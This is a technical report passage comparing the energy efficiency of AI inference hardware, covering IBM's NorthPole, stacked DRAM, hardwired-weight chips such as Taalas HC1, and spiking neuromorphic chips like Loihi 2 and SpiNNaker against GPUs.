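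IBM's system of 16 cards produced 28,356 tokens per second, and each user received a token about every millisecond. The cards drew 672 W, so they produced 42 tokens per joule. That was 72.7 times as many as Nvidia's H100 achieved at its lowest latency, although IBM's chip was made with a manufacturing process several generations older.

### What the factor of 72.7 depends on

The H100 reached its lowest latency by serving one request at a time, which is the least efficient way to run a GPU. The experiment also included larger batches and other GPUs.

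| GPU | Requests at once | Wait per token (ms) | Tokens per joule | NorthPole's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (4 nm) | 1 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 72.7 |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| A100 (7 nm) | 64 | 20 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| L4 (5 nm) | 1 | 9.3 | 1.5 | 28 |
| L4 | 64 | 46 | 19 | 2.2 |

NorthPole loses most of its advantage if a wait of 5 ms per token is acceptable instead of 2.5 ms. The L4, a low-power inference GPU, comes within a factor of 2.2 of NorthPole at 46 ms per token, which is still faster than most people read.

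The power comparison also favours NorthPole. Appuswamy and colleagues measured the power of their own cards but used a fixed figure for each GPU at every batch size, 700 W for the H100, which they acknowledge may understate the GPUs' efficiency. An H100 serving one request probably draws much less than 700 W, since the B300 in the Exstill test drew 461 W with one user and 869 W with sixteen. If the H100 drew a similar fraction of its 700 W, the 72.7 would fall to about 40.

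The GPUs also used 16-bit activations (the values passed between layers), while NorthPole used 4-bit ones, because IBM found no suitable GPU software for 4 bits. The power figures exclude the host server for both NorthPole and the GPUs. On the other hand, NorthPole was made on a 12 nm process, and a version made on a newer process should do better.

### The larger system

*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards in 18 servers that ran IBM's Granite 3.3 model, which has 8 billion weights. One copy of the model used 84 cards in six servers. It served 28 users with 2,000 tokens of context each, generating a token every 2.8 ms for each user and 10,341 tokens per second in total. With 4-bit weights and further training to recover accuracy, the model averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, compared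 with 56.4 for the 16-bit original.

The six servers drew 10 kW, measured this time for whole machines, so each token took about 1 J, compared with 0.024 J in 2024. The new model was less than three times the size but needed about 40 times the energy per token. Part of the increase comes from the servers, which each draw 615 W even when idle. The new model also used 8-bit activations and caches, which take up twice the space.

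Another cause is probably that many cards sat idle. Each of the model's 40 layers took two cards in sequence, so a token passed through about 80 stages. With 28 users and one request per stage, only about a third of the stages could be busy at once. More users would have kept more stages busy, but there was no room for their caches. When DeBole and colleagues doubled the context to 4,000 tokens, the number of users fell to 14 and the throughput halved.

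The NorthPole system's one token per joule is poor by the standards of heavily batched systems. Lenovo's Xeon server produced 2.2 tokens per joule on a model of the same size, and the B200 server produced 7.2 on a model nearly nine times as large. Per weight used, the B200 was about 60 times as efficient as the NorthPole system. NorthPole did deliver each user's tokens at least ten times faster than the Xeon. The comparison is rough because the models, prompt lengths and process nodes differ, but it confirms that NorthPole's energy advantage exists mainly for users who need their tokens within a few milliseconds, and that the cards' efficiency doesn't necessarily carry over to a full system.

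### How many chips a very large model needs

DeBole and colleagues calculate that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion weights, would need 440 NorthPole cards. Each card would hold about 270 million weights, or 70% of what could fit in its 192 MB at 4 bits per weight, because caches and intermediate results also need space.

The largest open model in the Exstill tests has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 GB, which would fill the core memory of about 7,300 NorthPole chips. At the gpt-oss ratio, the model would need about 10,300 cards, or 36 racks, drawing roughly a megawatt. The weights alone would fill 2,800 of Groq's newer chips, or 11 racks. Four processors with eight 48 GB HBM4 stacks each could hold all the weights, but would deliver tokens much more slowly.

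Much of this hardware would also be idle at any given time, because most models this large are mixtures of experts and use only a small part of their weights for each token. The cache would require more chips, because the 84-card system could hold only about 57,000 tokens of context in total, less than half of one 128,000-token conversation.

Newer manufacturing processes won't increase on-chip memory capacity much. Jouppi and colleagues found that at 7 nm, a square millimetre of on-chip memory held about a fifth of what ideal shrinking from 65 nm would have given, and they estimated that moving to 5 nm would add 13%. On-chip memory is therefore best suited to small models, or to small parts of a larger system.

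### Stacking DRAM on the processor

DRAM is much denser than on-chip memory, so another approach is to keep it but move it closer to the processor. Every bit from today's HBM stacks enters through the processor's edge, and *DeepStack* (2026) notes that the circuits for this connection occupy tens of square millimetres. Chipmakers can now place DRAM dies directly on top of the processor and join them with vertical wires and hybrid bonding, which connects two dies through tiny metal contacts instead of solder bumps. The connections can then cover the whole area of the chip.

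Ma and Patterson estimate that placing the arithmetic in the bottom die of an ordinary HBM stack would cut power by a factor of two to three at the same bandwidth. In the 70B example, reading the weights for a single user would then take about 0.9 to 1.4 J per token instead of 2.8 J. Custom stacks with more connections could do better. Dally expects them to deliver ten times the bandwidth with less energy per bit, at about the same total power.

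Heat is the main difficulty, because a stack has less surface for cooling than the same dies side by side. Decode needs little arithmetic for each byte it reads, so Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor slowly and at low voltage. That would suit a chip that only produces tokens, but not one that also trains models or processes long prompts.

Putting the arithmetic inside the DRAM die would shorten the journey further still. Ma and Patterson credit this approach with five to ten times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory, against two to five times for a separate die nearby. They nevertheless prefer the separate die for data centres. Software would have to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to communicate, and manufacturing processes designed for DRAM make poor arithmetic circuits. *Tri-Stack-PIM* (2026) raises the same objection to DRAM processes. (Analog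 chips that compute with the memory cells themselves are a different idea, covered in a later section.)

Smaller memory stacks could also save energy without being placed on top of the processor. *RPU* models a 768 MB stack whose shorter wires reduce the energy to 1.45 pJ per bit. Each gigabyte would cost 1.8 times as much as in HBM3E, but the stack would deliver five times the bandwidth per dollar. According to Ma and Patterson, stacks of flash memory would have about ten times the capacity of HBM at the same bandwidth but use up to twice the power, so their benefit would come from needing fewer processors.

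Stacked memory is a central part of *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year roadmap by Chen, Cong and other researchers from universities and chip companies. The roadmap's goal, which is not a forecast, is a thousandfold gain in AI efficiency from better models and hardware together.

### Building the weights into the wiring

The most extreme option is to manufacture the weights as part of the chip. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, did this with Llama 3.1 8B in its HC1 chip, which has about 53 billion transistors on a 6 nm process. According to *Ankhdjet* (2026), an open-source project along similar lines, each memory cell is a single transistor, and its value depends on whether a tiny metal connection is present. Ordinary on-chip memory needs six transistors per bit. Only the cache still needs rewritable memory.

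Taalas's HC1 chip has a clear advantage in speed. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, a post by Taalas's co-founder Bajic, reports 17,000 tokens per second for one user, while The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts Cerebras at about 2,000 and Groq at about 600 on the same model. Bajic also claims a tenfold saving in power, but the published figures don't settle how much energy a token takes. A Taalas server draws 2.5 kW, so a token would take 0.15 J if the server had only one user. It probably serves several, which would reduce the figure. A heavily batched B200 would need about 0.016 J per token for a model of this size, if its energy scales with the number of weights, so HC1 hasn't been shown to use less energy than a well-used GPU.

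HC1 gives up some accuracy for density by using weights of 3 or 6 bits, and Bajic concedes some loss of quality. Manohararajah and Thangarasa compared the public service's answers with those of 35 compressed versions of the same model, and estimated that HC1 predicts text about as well as a model with 1.7 billion weights. Their estimate comes from a competitor. The second generation of the chip will use standard 4-bit numbers.

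A new model also requires a new chip. Taalas says it needs two months to produce one, and *Ankhdjet* reports that only two of the chip's metal layers have to change. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) similarly proposes storing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in the upper metal wires, so that all the chips holding parts of the model could share masks for the lower layers, which are the most expensive to make. An operator would still have to keep a model in service long enough to recover the cost of the chips, even though better models appear every few months.

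Exstill's own design is a compromise that fixes the structure of the model in the circuits but leaves the weights loadable. In simulation, a chip built for Qwen3-1.7B uses about 3 mJ per token, 3.4 times the energy of the arithmetic alone. The B300 used 347 mJ at its most efficient setting, or 115 times as much. The company reduces its chip's energy to 0.52 mJ per token by redesigning the model along with the chip. Exstill has not yet manufactured either design, and Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that better-tuned GPU software would halve the designs' advantage.

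When AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026, it said it would develop systems that use Taalas's hardwired-chip technology alongside its own Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2026). It completed the purchase in November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026).

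## How does neuromorphic hardware work, and when should it save energy?

The chips in the previous sections all do the same computation, matrix multiplication, and differ in how much energy they use for everything else. Neuromorphic hardware changes the computation. Its artificial neurons exchange short pulses, called spikes, and a connection does work only when a spike arrives. Whether this saves energy depends mostly on how many spikes a network needs.

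### Mead's factor of a billion

Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, introduced the idea in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990). A microprocessor of the time used about 10^-7 joules per operation. Mead estimated that the brain has 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each receives about ten nerve pulses per second. The brain would then do 10^16 operations per second on a few watts, using roughly 10^-16 joules per operation, a billion times less than the microprocessor. He expected digital chips to become another hundred times more efficient before they reached physical limits, which would still leave the brain 10 million times more efficient.

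Mead was too pessimistic about digital chips. Nvidia's H100 performs 2.9 trillion 8-bit operations per joule at its peak, about 3,000 times the limit he expected. The comparison is loose, because his figure was for a whole microprocessor instruction, and much of the later gain came from using shorter numbers and applying each instruction to many numbers at once.

Mead also tried to explain why a digital operation took a million times as much energy as switching one transistor. He attributed a factor of 100 to wires, which hold far more charge than the transistors they connect, and a factor of 10,000 to the number of transistors that switch in a typical operation. He thought keeping data local would cut energy use by a factor of 10 to 100 in digital or analog chips. To recover the rest, designers would have to use the physics of the device to compute. For example, when several currents flow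 into one wire, the total current is their sum, so the wire adds without any logic gates.

Mead's group built a "silicon retina" this way. A grid of resistors computed the average brightness around each pixel, and the pixel's output was the difference between its own brightness and that average. Mead estimated that each equivalent operation took 10^-11 joules, 10,000 times less than in digital hardware but 100,000 times more than in the brain.

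### What people call neuromorphic

According to the lecture page *Neuromorphic engineering*, the field's original definition covers artificial systems that use "the physical properties of, or the information representations found in, biological nervous systems". This includes quite different machines, several of which Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) compare in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*.

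| Chip | Circuits | Process node | How it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (IBM) | Digital | 28 nm | Spiking neurons |
| Loihi 2 (Intel) | Digital | 7 nm | Spiking neurons that users can program |
| SpiNNaker2 (SpiNNcloud Systems) | Digital | 22 nm | Small processors with accelerators for spiking and conventional networks |
| BrainScaleS-2 (Heidelberg University) | Mixed analog and digital | 65 nm | Analog neurons and synapses that exchange digital spikes |
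| HERMES (IBM) | Mixed analog and digital | 14 nm | Ordinary MACs inside an analog memory array, without spikes |

Only BrainScaleS-2 and HERMES compute with device physics as Mead proposed. The digital chips rely on locality, as does NorthPole, which some people also call neuromorphic. In this report, "neuromorphic hardware" mainly means chips that run spiking networks and compute only when events arrive.

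### A neuron that remembers

A unit in a conventional network adds up its weighted inputs once and passes on a number. A spiking neuron keeps an internal state, the membrane potential, from one time step to the next. The most common version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

u(t) = β × u(t − 1) + (sum of the weights of all inputs that spiked at step t)

Here u is the potential, and β, a number between 0 and 1, makes old input fade. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and its potential drops, either to a fixed value or by the amount of the threshold.

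The small layer from the first section shows how spikes can replace numbers. Its inputs were 4, 1 and 0, so over four steps the first input spikes four times, the second once and the third never. Suppose the second input spikes at step 3, β is 1 (no leak), the threshold is 1, and each spike lowers the potential by 1.

| Step | Inputs that spike | Potential of first output | Potential of second output |
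|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | First | 1, spikes, falls to 0 | −2 |
| 3 | First and second | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | First | 0 | −1 |

The first output spikes once and the second never spikes, which matches the conventional layer's result of (1, 0). But the match depends on timing. If the second input spikes at step 1 instead, the second output's potential jumps to −1 + 3 = 2 and it spikes when it should not. Longer runs reduce such errors but require more steps.

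### The path of one spike

When a neuron on Loihi 2 crosses its threshold, the chip sends a message, which *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) describes as 24 bits long. The message is a packet rather than a value in a fixed position in a matrix, so routers have to pass it across the chip to the cores that hold the receiving neurons.

*Comparison of Artificial and Spiking Neural Networks on Digital Hardware* (Davidson and Furber, 2021) describes what typically happens next. The core looks up the sender in a table that lists the receiving neurons and the weight of each connection. For each one, it reads the weight and the receiving neuron's state from memory, adds the weight to the state and writes the result back. This work at one connection is called a synaptic operation.

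Loihi 2 uses small memories close to where it computes. Each core has 32 KB for neuron states and up to 128 KB for weights (*Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, 2025), and a chip holds about a million neurons and 120 million synapses (*Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2*, 2026). The cores run without a shared clock but wait for one another at the end of each time step (*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, 2025). Each neuron then applies its leak and checks its threshold.

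A spiking layer avoids two kinds of work that a conventional layer does. A spike is either present or absent, so the core adds the weight without multiplying. An input that doesn't spike, like the third one in the example, requires no message, memory read or addition.

In return, the chip has to route each spike with its address, read and write neuron states at every step, and repeat the work for every further spike. The first input in the example spiked four times and reached two neurons, so it alone caused eight synaptic operations. The whole layer took ten, while the conventional version took six MACs, or four if it also skipped the zero.

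TrueNorth shows roughly how much of the energy goes to these other tasks. Katti and colleagues list it at 26 billion synaptic operations per second on 65 milliwatts, or 2.5 pJ per operation. That is more than 80 times Horowitz's figure of 0.03 pJ for an 8-bit addition.

### Deriving the break-even point

Suppose each input spikes with probability r in each of T time steps. It then sends r × T spikes on average, and each one costs an addition and a memory read at every connection. The conventional layer does one MAC and one memory read per connection. The spiking layer therefore uses less energy when

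r × T < (MAC energy + memory energy) / (add energy + memory energy).

If reading memory took no energy, Horowitz's 8-bit figures would put the break-even point at 0.23 / 0.03, or about 7.7 spikes per input. But reading 8 bytes from a small on-chip memory takes 10 pJ, or 1.25 pJ per one-byte weight. Adding this to both energies lowers the break-even point to 1.48 / 1.28, or about 1.2 spikes per input.

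| Energy figures for 8-bit numbers | Break-even without memory | Break-even with one weight read |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| 7 nm | 11 | 1.07 |

With newer manufacturing processes, spiking hardware's energy advantage grows if only arithmetic is counted but shrinks once memory reads are included, because the energy needed for reads has fallen less than the energy needed for arithmetic. As reads make up more of the total, the ratio between the energy of conventional and spiking operations approaches 1, and avoiding the multiplication saves almost nothing.

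The formula favours spiking networks in two ways. First, it assumes that the conventional chip reads a weight afresh for every MAC. A chip that used each weight 64 times per read would spend about 0.25 pJ per MAC in total, and a spiking network would then need fewer than 0.2 spikes per input to save energy. Second, the formula ignores zeros in the conventional network. If the conventional chip skips them, as some do, the limit becomes 1.2 spikes per *nonzero* input. Each nonzero input needs at least one spike, which leaves a margin of at most 0.2 spikes.

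Neuromorphic hardware is more likely to save energy when a language model serves a single user, because a conventional chip then can't reuse the model's weights across requests. The threshold of 1.2 applies in this case, provided the weights fit on the chip.

### Estimates that leave out memory

Many papers on spiking networks use the version of the formula that leaves out the energy of memory access. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) assigns 4.6 pJ to each MAC in the conventional network and 0.9 pJ to each addition in the spiking one, both Horowitz's figures for 32-bit floating-point numbers. It multiplies the additions by the firing rate and the number of steps, but leaves out the energy of reading weights and delivering spikes. *The Dormant Spiking Neuron* (October 2026) uses the same figures.

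Besides leaving out memory, the comparison assumes a 32-bit conventional network, but engineers now run these in 8 or 4 bits. An 8-bit MAC takes 0.23 pJ, a quarter of the energy of the 32-bit addition that a spiking network performs for each spike. A spiking network with 32-bit weights would therefore use more energy on arithmetic than an 8-bit conventional one, unless each input sent fewer than about 0.26 spikes on average. Spiking chips can use short weights too, but then the comparison has to use the 8-bit figures on both sides.

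A one-bit spike takes less space than an 8- or 16-bit activation, which saves energy, but it doesn't reduce the number of weight reads. Every spike that arrives needs another weight read unless the chip can hold the weights close to the adders between steps. Some defenders of spiking networks argue that counting memory would help their case because spikes are smaller. *SNNLP* (2024) makes this argument for language tasks, but it models only the energy of computation and leaves memory to future work.

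Lemaire, Novac and colleagues (2022) estimated in *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency* that their spiking networks were 6 to 8 times more efficient than conventional ones on static, dynamic and event-based data. By the formula with one weight read, a sixfold saving would require about 0.2 spikes per input. A very sparse network could spike that rarely, but the advantage shrinks if the conventional network has many zeros to skip.

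### Putting memory back in

Davidson and Furber work in the Manchester group that built SpiNNaker, a million-core machine for simulating spiking networks, so they had no obvious reason to be hostile to spiking networks. They used energy figures from the design of SpiNNaker2 at 22 nm, where reading 32 bits from memory takes about as much energy as a MAC and five times as much as an addition. They counted 12 units of energy per connection for a conventional network and 7 for each spike, so the two kinds of network use the same energy at 1.72 spikes per connection.

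Even this threshold may be a little high. Davidson and Furber assume that writing to memory takes about as much energy as reading, but they use only a fifth of that in their calculation. With the higher figure, the threshold drops to 16 / 11, or 1.45. Adding a weight read for each connection would lower it to 1.31, close to the simple formula. They also leave out the energy used to send spikes, and note that this omission favours the spiking network.

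In *Are SNNs really more energy-efficient than ANNs?*, Dampfhoffer and colleagues compared spiking neural networks (SNNs) with conventional artificial neural networks (ANNs) that reuse data and skip zeros. They estimated that the two break even at between 0.15 and 1.38 spikes per synapse, depending on how efficient the conventional design is. The formula gives a similar range, from 0.2 with heavy weight reuse to 1.2 with none.

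### Matching the two networks fairly

A spiking network and a conventional one may differ in accuracy as well as energy use, so a fair comparison needs closely matched networks. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares a spiking network that runs for 15 time steps with a conventional network that has the same structure and weights but 4-bit activations. A neuron that can spike at most once per step sends between 0 and T spikes in T steps, so its spike count has T + 1 possible values. Fifteen steps therefore give 16 values, as many as a 4-bit number has. *Are Conventional SNNs Really Efficient?* (Shen et al.) likewise treats time steps and activation bits as parts of a single "bit budget".

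This equivalence shows how wasteful it is to send numbers as spike counts. Each extra bit of precision roughly doubles the number of steps, while the conventional network just sends one more bit.

Yan and colleagues then add the energy of weight reads, neuron states and communication. They assume 3 pJ per bit for sending a spike to a neighbouring core, taken from Intel's first Loihi chip, and 0.25 pJ per bit for sending a dense block of data. With five time steps, the spiking network uses less energy only if fewer than 5.7% of its possible spikes occur. This limit is closer to Davidson and Furber's result than it looks, because the conventional network here has zeros for 80% of its activations and skips them when that helps. At 5.7%, an input sends 0.285 spikes on average, or about 1.4 per nonzero activation.

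Real networks mostly spike more often than this. Yan and colleagues recorded the activity of several trained networks and fed it into their energy model.

| Network and task | Time steps | Spike rate | Spiking energy (conventional = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, small images (CIFAR-10) | 3 | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| VGG16, small images (CIFAR-10) | 5 | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| VGG16, small images (CIFAR-10) | 8 | 8.5% | 1.97 |
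| RepVGG, ImageNet photographs | 10 | 12.4% | 2.23 |
| Transformer, sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 3 | 34% | 1.50 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 15 | not given | 3.79 |

The one spiking network that breaks even classifies only 82% of the images correctly, compared with about 92% for the five-step version. Language models do worst because their neurons fire so often that sending dense data is more efficient. The spiking network then sends 15 bits, one per step, for every 4 bits its non-spiking partner sends, and this ratio of 3.75 accounts for nearly all of the 3.79.

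These results depend heavily on the energy needed to deliver spikes. Raising or lowering the communication energies by 50% moves the 5.7% threshold to anywhere between 3.4% and 10.8%. If sending a spike took four times as much energy per bit as sending dense data, instead of twelve times, the spiking version of VGG16 would use less energy in 11 of 12 cases. If the energy per bit were equal, it would use 13 to 41% less in all 12.

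The model may also overestimate the energy needed to deliver spikes, because it counts a spike's journey once for every neuron that receives it, while a core that holds thousands of neurons can use one message for all of them. In the model's test of a typical spiking network, with four steps and a 10% spike rate, the spiking version used less energy when the average journey was shorter than about half a hop between cores. That advantage nearly disappeared when both chips could reuse their weights many times. But the model also omits control energy, and Yan and colleagues think this omission slightly favours the spiking network.

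Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026), in *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs*, reach a conclusion more favourable to spiking networks, with memory energy included. For time series, they matched networks by how many regions each can divide its possible inputs into. In theory, a spiking network gains regions with every time step and a conventional one with every layer, so the conventional network may need to be deep to match it. Compared this way, conventional networks use less energy only in specific regimes.

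The comparison is weak because it matches the networks by their theoretical maximum number of regions. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues counted the regions in randomly initialised networks, the number grew much faster with width in conventional networks than in spiking ones. They also assumed that the conventional network performs every multiplication by zero.

### Getting by with fewer spikes

The most promising reply to the critics is to put more information into each spike, as Davidson and Furber themselves recommended. In time-to-first-spike coding, a neuron sends at most one spike, whose timing encodes the value. When Yan and colleagues modelled such a code for VGG16, the spiking network used less energy than the non-spiking one in five of six configurations on CIFAR-10 and two of six on the harder CIFAR-100. The best saving was about a third. An ordinary network with 8-bit activations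 also sends one message per value, so little more energy can be saved unless more neurons stay silent.

Spikes can also carry numbers. Loihi 2 supports these "graded" spikes, but its predecessor did not. *All in one timestep* (2025) compared networks that spread binary spikes over several steps with networks that sent one multi-level spike in a single step. With four steps, the binary versions used 0.65 times the energy of a conventional network, and with eight they used 1.10 times. The corresponding multi-level versions used 0.34 and 0.40 times. Most of the saving came from memory, which took about a thousand times as much energy as the synaptic operations.

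With graded spikes, the core again has to multiply each weight by the spike's value. The result is a conventional low-precision network on hardware that skips zeros well. That may be a good design, but the spikes add little to the energy saving, which comes mainly from sparsity.

Language models remain the hardest test. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its spiking models, with up to 14 billion weights, use up to 13 times less energy than a 4-bit baseline. The method allows negative spikes, which halves the number of steps, and cuts the firing rate from about 50% to between 10 and 20%. With eight steps, for example, that is 0.8 to 1.6 spikes per input. The arithmetic might use much less energy, but a chip that read a weight for each spike would save at most a fifth of its weight reads. A thirteenfold saving for the whole chip therefore looks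 unlikely without far fewer spikes or much better weight reuse.

### Training

How engineers train a spiking network affects how many spikes it needs. The easy method is conversion, in which they train a conventional network on GPUs, copy its weights and replace each activation with a spike rate, as in the worked example. The converted network usually needs many time steps for good accuracy, which uses up the energy saving.

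Direct training can produce networks that need fewer steps, but ordinary training doesn't work on spikes because it relies on knowing how a small change in a weight would change the output. A small change usually leaves a neuron's spikes unchanged, so the slope is zero except at the threshold, where the output jumps. Surrogate gradients get around this by using the true spike in the forward pass and the slope of a smooth curve in the backward pass.

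The backward pass has to go through every time step as well as every layer, so the computer must store the neurons' states for all of them. Those states can be nonzero even when the neurons are silent, so sparsity saves less than it does during inference. *SATA* (2022), which proposes a chip for training spiking networks, found that training one with eight time steps took 1.27 times the energy of training a conventional network, even when both used sparsity. In the backward stage, the spiking network's computation took 2.74 times as much energy as the conventional network's.

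GPUs suit training because they have large memories, handle batches well and run mature software. A neuromorphic core with 160 KB of memory and 8-bit weights has little space for a long history of activity or for very small weight updates. According to Katti and colleagues, most neuromorphic processors therefore run networks trained elsewhere. *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) uses a training method built around spike events, but it still trains the network in separate simulation software and then converts it for Loihi 2.

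Loihi 2 can also learn on the chip, using rules that change each weight based on the activity of the two neurons it connects and a broadcast signal, such as a reward. These rules avoid the long backward pass. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* uses such a rule to add new knowledge to a deployed system. Local rules have not replaced backward-pass training for large models.

### Inputs that arrive as events

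The case for spikes is much stronger when the input is already sparse. The pixels of an event camera, for example, report only changes in brightness, so a still scene produces almost no data. A conventional network would normally collect the events into frames and process every frame, including the empty parts, whereas an event-driven chip can stay nearly idle until something moves.

Energy models and surveys mostly agree on this. *To Spike or Not To Spike* found that conventional networks currently process static data more efficiently, while spiking networks often do better on data from event-based sensors. The hardware survey by Xu and colleagues likewise finds the most robust energy savings in always-on sensing and in tasks that unfold over time. A sensor that listens for a rare sound also handles a single stream of data and has no time to collect a batch, so a conventional chip loses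 its main way of spreading the energy of memory reads over many inputs.

Ordinary programmable cores can also skip silent inputs if they have instructions for sparse data. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) added such instructions, and the cores then used 2.4 to 4.4 times less energy on a layer of a spiking network than LSMCore, a dedicated spiking processor.

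The most efficient method can also differ from layer to layer. Under Yan and colleagues' assumptions, sending individual spikes stops saving energy once more than about 12 to 17% of the possible spikes occur, and a compiler could choose the method that uses less energy for each layer. Dampfhoffer and colleagues similarly suggest hybrid chips that use event-driven processing in very sparse layers and dense parallel arithmetic in the rest.

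## Does neuromorphic hardware beat GPUs in measurements?

Measurements on real chips mostly match the energy models in the previous section, which predict savings when spikes are rare and inputs arrive one at a time. Neuromorphic chips have large leads on small sensing tasks and a modest lead on one small language model. They have no clear lead in simulating brain tissue, the task that seems to suit them best. The size of each lead depends heavily on the competing chip and on how much of the power the testers count.

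### Sounds and images from sensors

Intel states that systems built on its Loihi chips can use 100 times less energy than conventional CPUs and GPUs on inference and optimisation problems, and run up to 50 times faster. For these figures it cites a 2021 survey of Loihi results by Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel, and a 2024 paper on audio and video processing.

A newer test shows how much such a ratio can depend on idle power. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) describes an autoencoder that listens for unusual machine noises. The network learns to reproduce normal inputs, so a poor reproduction signals a fault. The test compared a system of 16 Loihi 2 chips with a Haswell Xeon CPU and an Nvidia V100S GPU, a variant of the V100. Loihi 2 processed a sample in 48 microseconds, faster than the CPU or the GPU. Its dynamic energy, meaning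 the energy above what the chips use when idle, was 132 times lower than the GPU's. But about 16 of the system's 17 watts were static power, which the chips draw even when idle.

| What the Loihi 2 figure includes | Energy per sample (mJ) | Advantage over the GPU | Advantage over the CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic energy only | 0.041 | 132 | 496 |
| All the power of one chip (projected) | 0.127 | 42 | 159 |
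| All the power of the 16-chip system | 0.816 | 6.6 | 25 |

The lower two rows understate Loihi 2's advantage, because they still count only dynamic energy for the GPU and CPU. The advantage for whole machines is therefore larger than 6.6.

The test also ran the chips at full speed, about 20,000 samples per second, which is far more than a microphone on one machine would supply. In constant monitoring at ten samples per second, the 1.78 watts of static power in a single Loihi 2 chip would add up to 178 mJ per sample, over 4,000 times the chip's dynamic energy.

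Chips designed for sensors do much better on idle power. Speck combines sensing with a spiking processor on one chip. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* cites a static power of 0.42 milliwatts for Speck and a total of 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical vision tasks. A one-watt-hour battery would run it for between three days and two months. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU board for robots and cameras, can draw 15 watts, at least a thousand times as much. A microcontroller or a small conventional AI chip would be a fairer comparison, because nobody would choose a GPU for a battery-powered sensor.

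GPUs also do badly on small networks because of the time it takes to launch each GPU program, which has little to do with spikes. *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025) ran small spiking networks on the Jetson, which had to launch three GPU programs for every time step. Each launch took about 10 microseconds, however small the network, so the Jetson used about the same energy for every network tested when it processed one sample at a time. The researchers also tried batches of up to 128 samples to find its lowest energy per sample. Batching is fair for recorded data but not for a live sensor.

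Some of the networks in the same test used synaptic delays, which make a spike arrive several steps after the neuron sends it and can help a network recognise patterns in time. Delays raised the Jetson's energy use about sixfold but Loihi 2's only slightly.

Results like these are hard to compare because each group chooses its own task, competing hardware and way of measuring power. NeuroBench, a benchmark that a large group of academic and industrial researchers published in 2025, sets common tasks for the field. It separates hardware-independent measures, such as the number of synaptic operations, from the speed and energy use of complete systems.

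### Simulating brain tissue

Neuroscientists simulate networks whose neurons communicate by spikes as models of the brain, rather than as substitutes for conventional neural networks. The standard test is a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects the results. A valid entry has to reproduce the firing statistics of a reference simulation, so a system can't win by being inaccurate. The measure is energy per synaptic event (one spike arriving at one synapse).

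SpiNNaker, the million-core machine from Manchester, did poorly at first. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reports that it used 5,900 nanojoules (nJ, billionths of a joule) per synaptic event on the cortex model, about the same as a cluster of ordinary CPUs, whereas earlier publications had given figures of 20 or 110 nJ. (Senk and colleagues list 4,400 nJ for the same study.) One reason was that SpiNNaker's designers planned for time steps of 1 millisecond, but the cortex model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds, according to *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026). The machine had to run 20 times slower than real time, drawing power throughout.

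In the same year, Knight and Nowotny ran the model on a single V100 GPU at 470 nJ per event, about a ninth of SpiNNaker's energy. Better software then let SpiNNaker run the model in real time at about 600 nJ per event, still more than the GPU used.

| Year | System | Speed (real time = 1) | Energy per synaptic event (nJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 0.05 | 4,400 |
| 2018 | One V100 GPU | 0.5 | 470 |
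| 2019 | SpiNNaker, new software | 1 | 600 |
| 2022 | One server with two AMD CPUs | 1.5 | 330 |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 GPU | 3.7 | 74 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs (neuroAIx) | 20 | 48 |
| 2024 | One FPGA | 1.3 | 9 to 21 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore IPUs | 23 | 13 |

The comparison puts SpiNNaker's design at a disadvantage, because its chips use a 130 nm process and the V100 a 12 nm one. Senk and colleagues project that the same design on a modern process would run faster than all recent CPU and GPU systems, assuming that speed grows with the number of transistors and that the software keeps up. They also expect SpiNNaker's successor, SpiNNaker2, to be about ten times as energy-efficient. It would then use roughly 60 nJ per event, close to what the RTX 4090 already achieves.

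The energy figures also cover different parts of each system. The 13 nJ for the IPUs covers only the chips, whereas the 48 nJ for the FPGA cluster includes external memory and other parts of the boards. The lowest figure for the single FPGA, 9 nJ, is an estimate for its logic fabric alone. Twofold or threefold differences between the last few rows therefore mean little.

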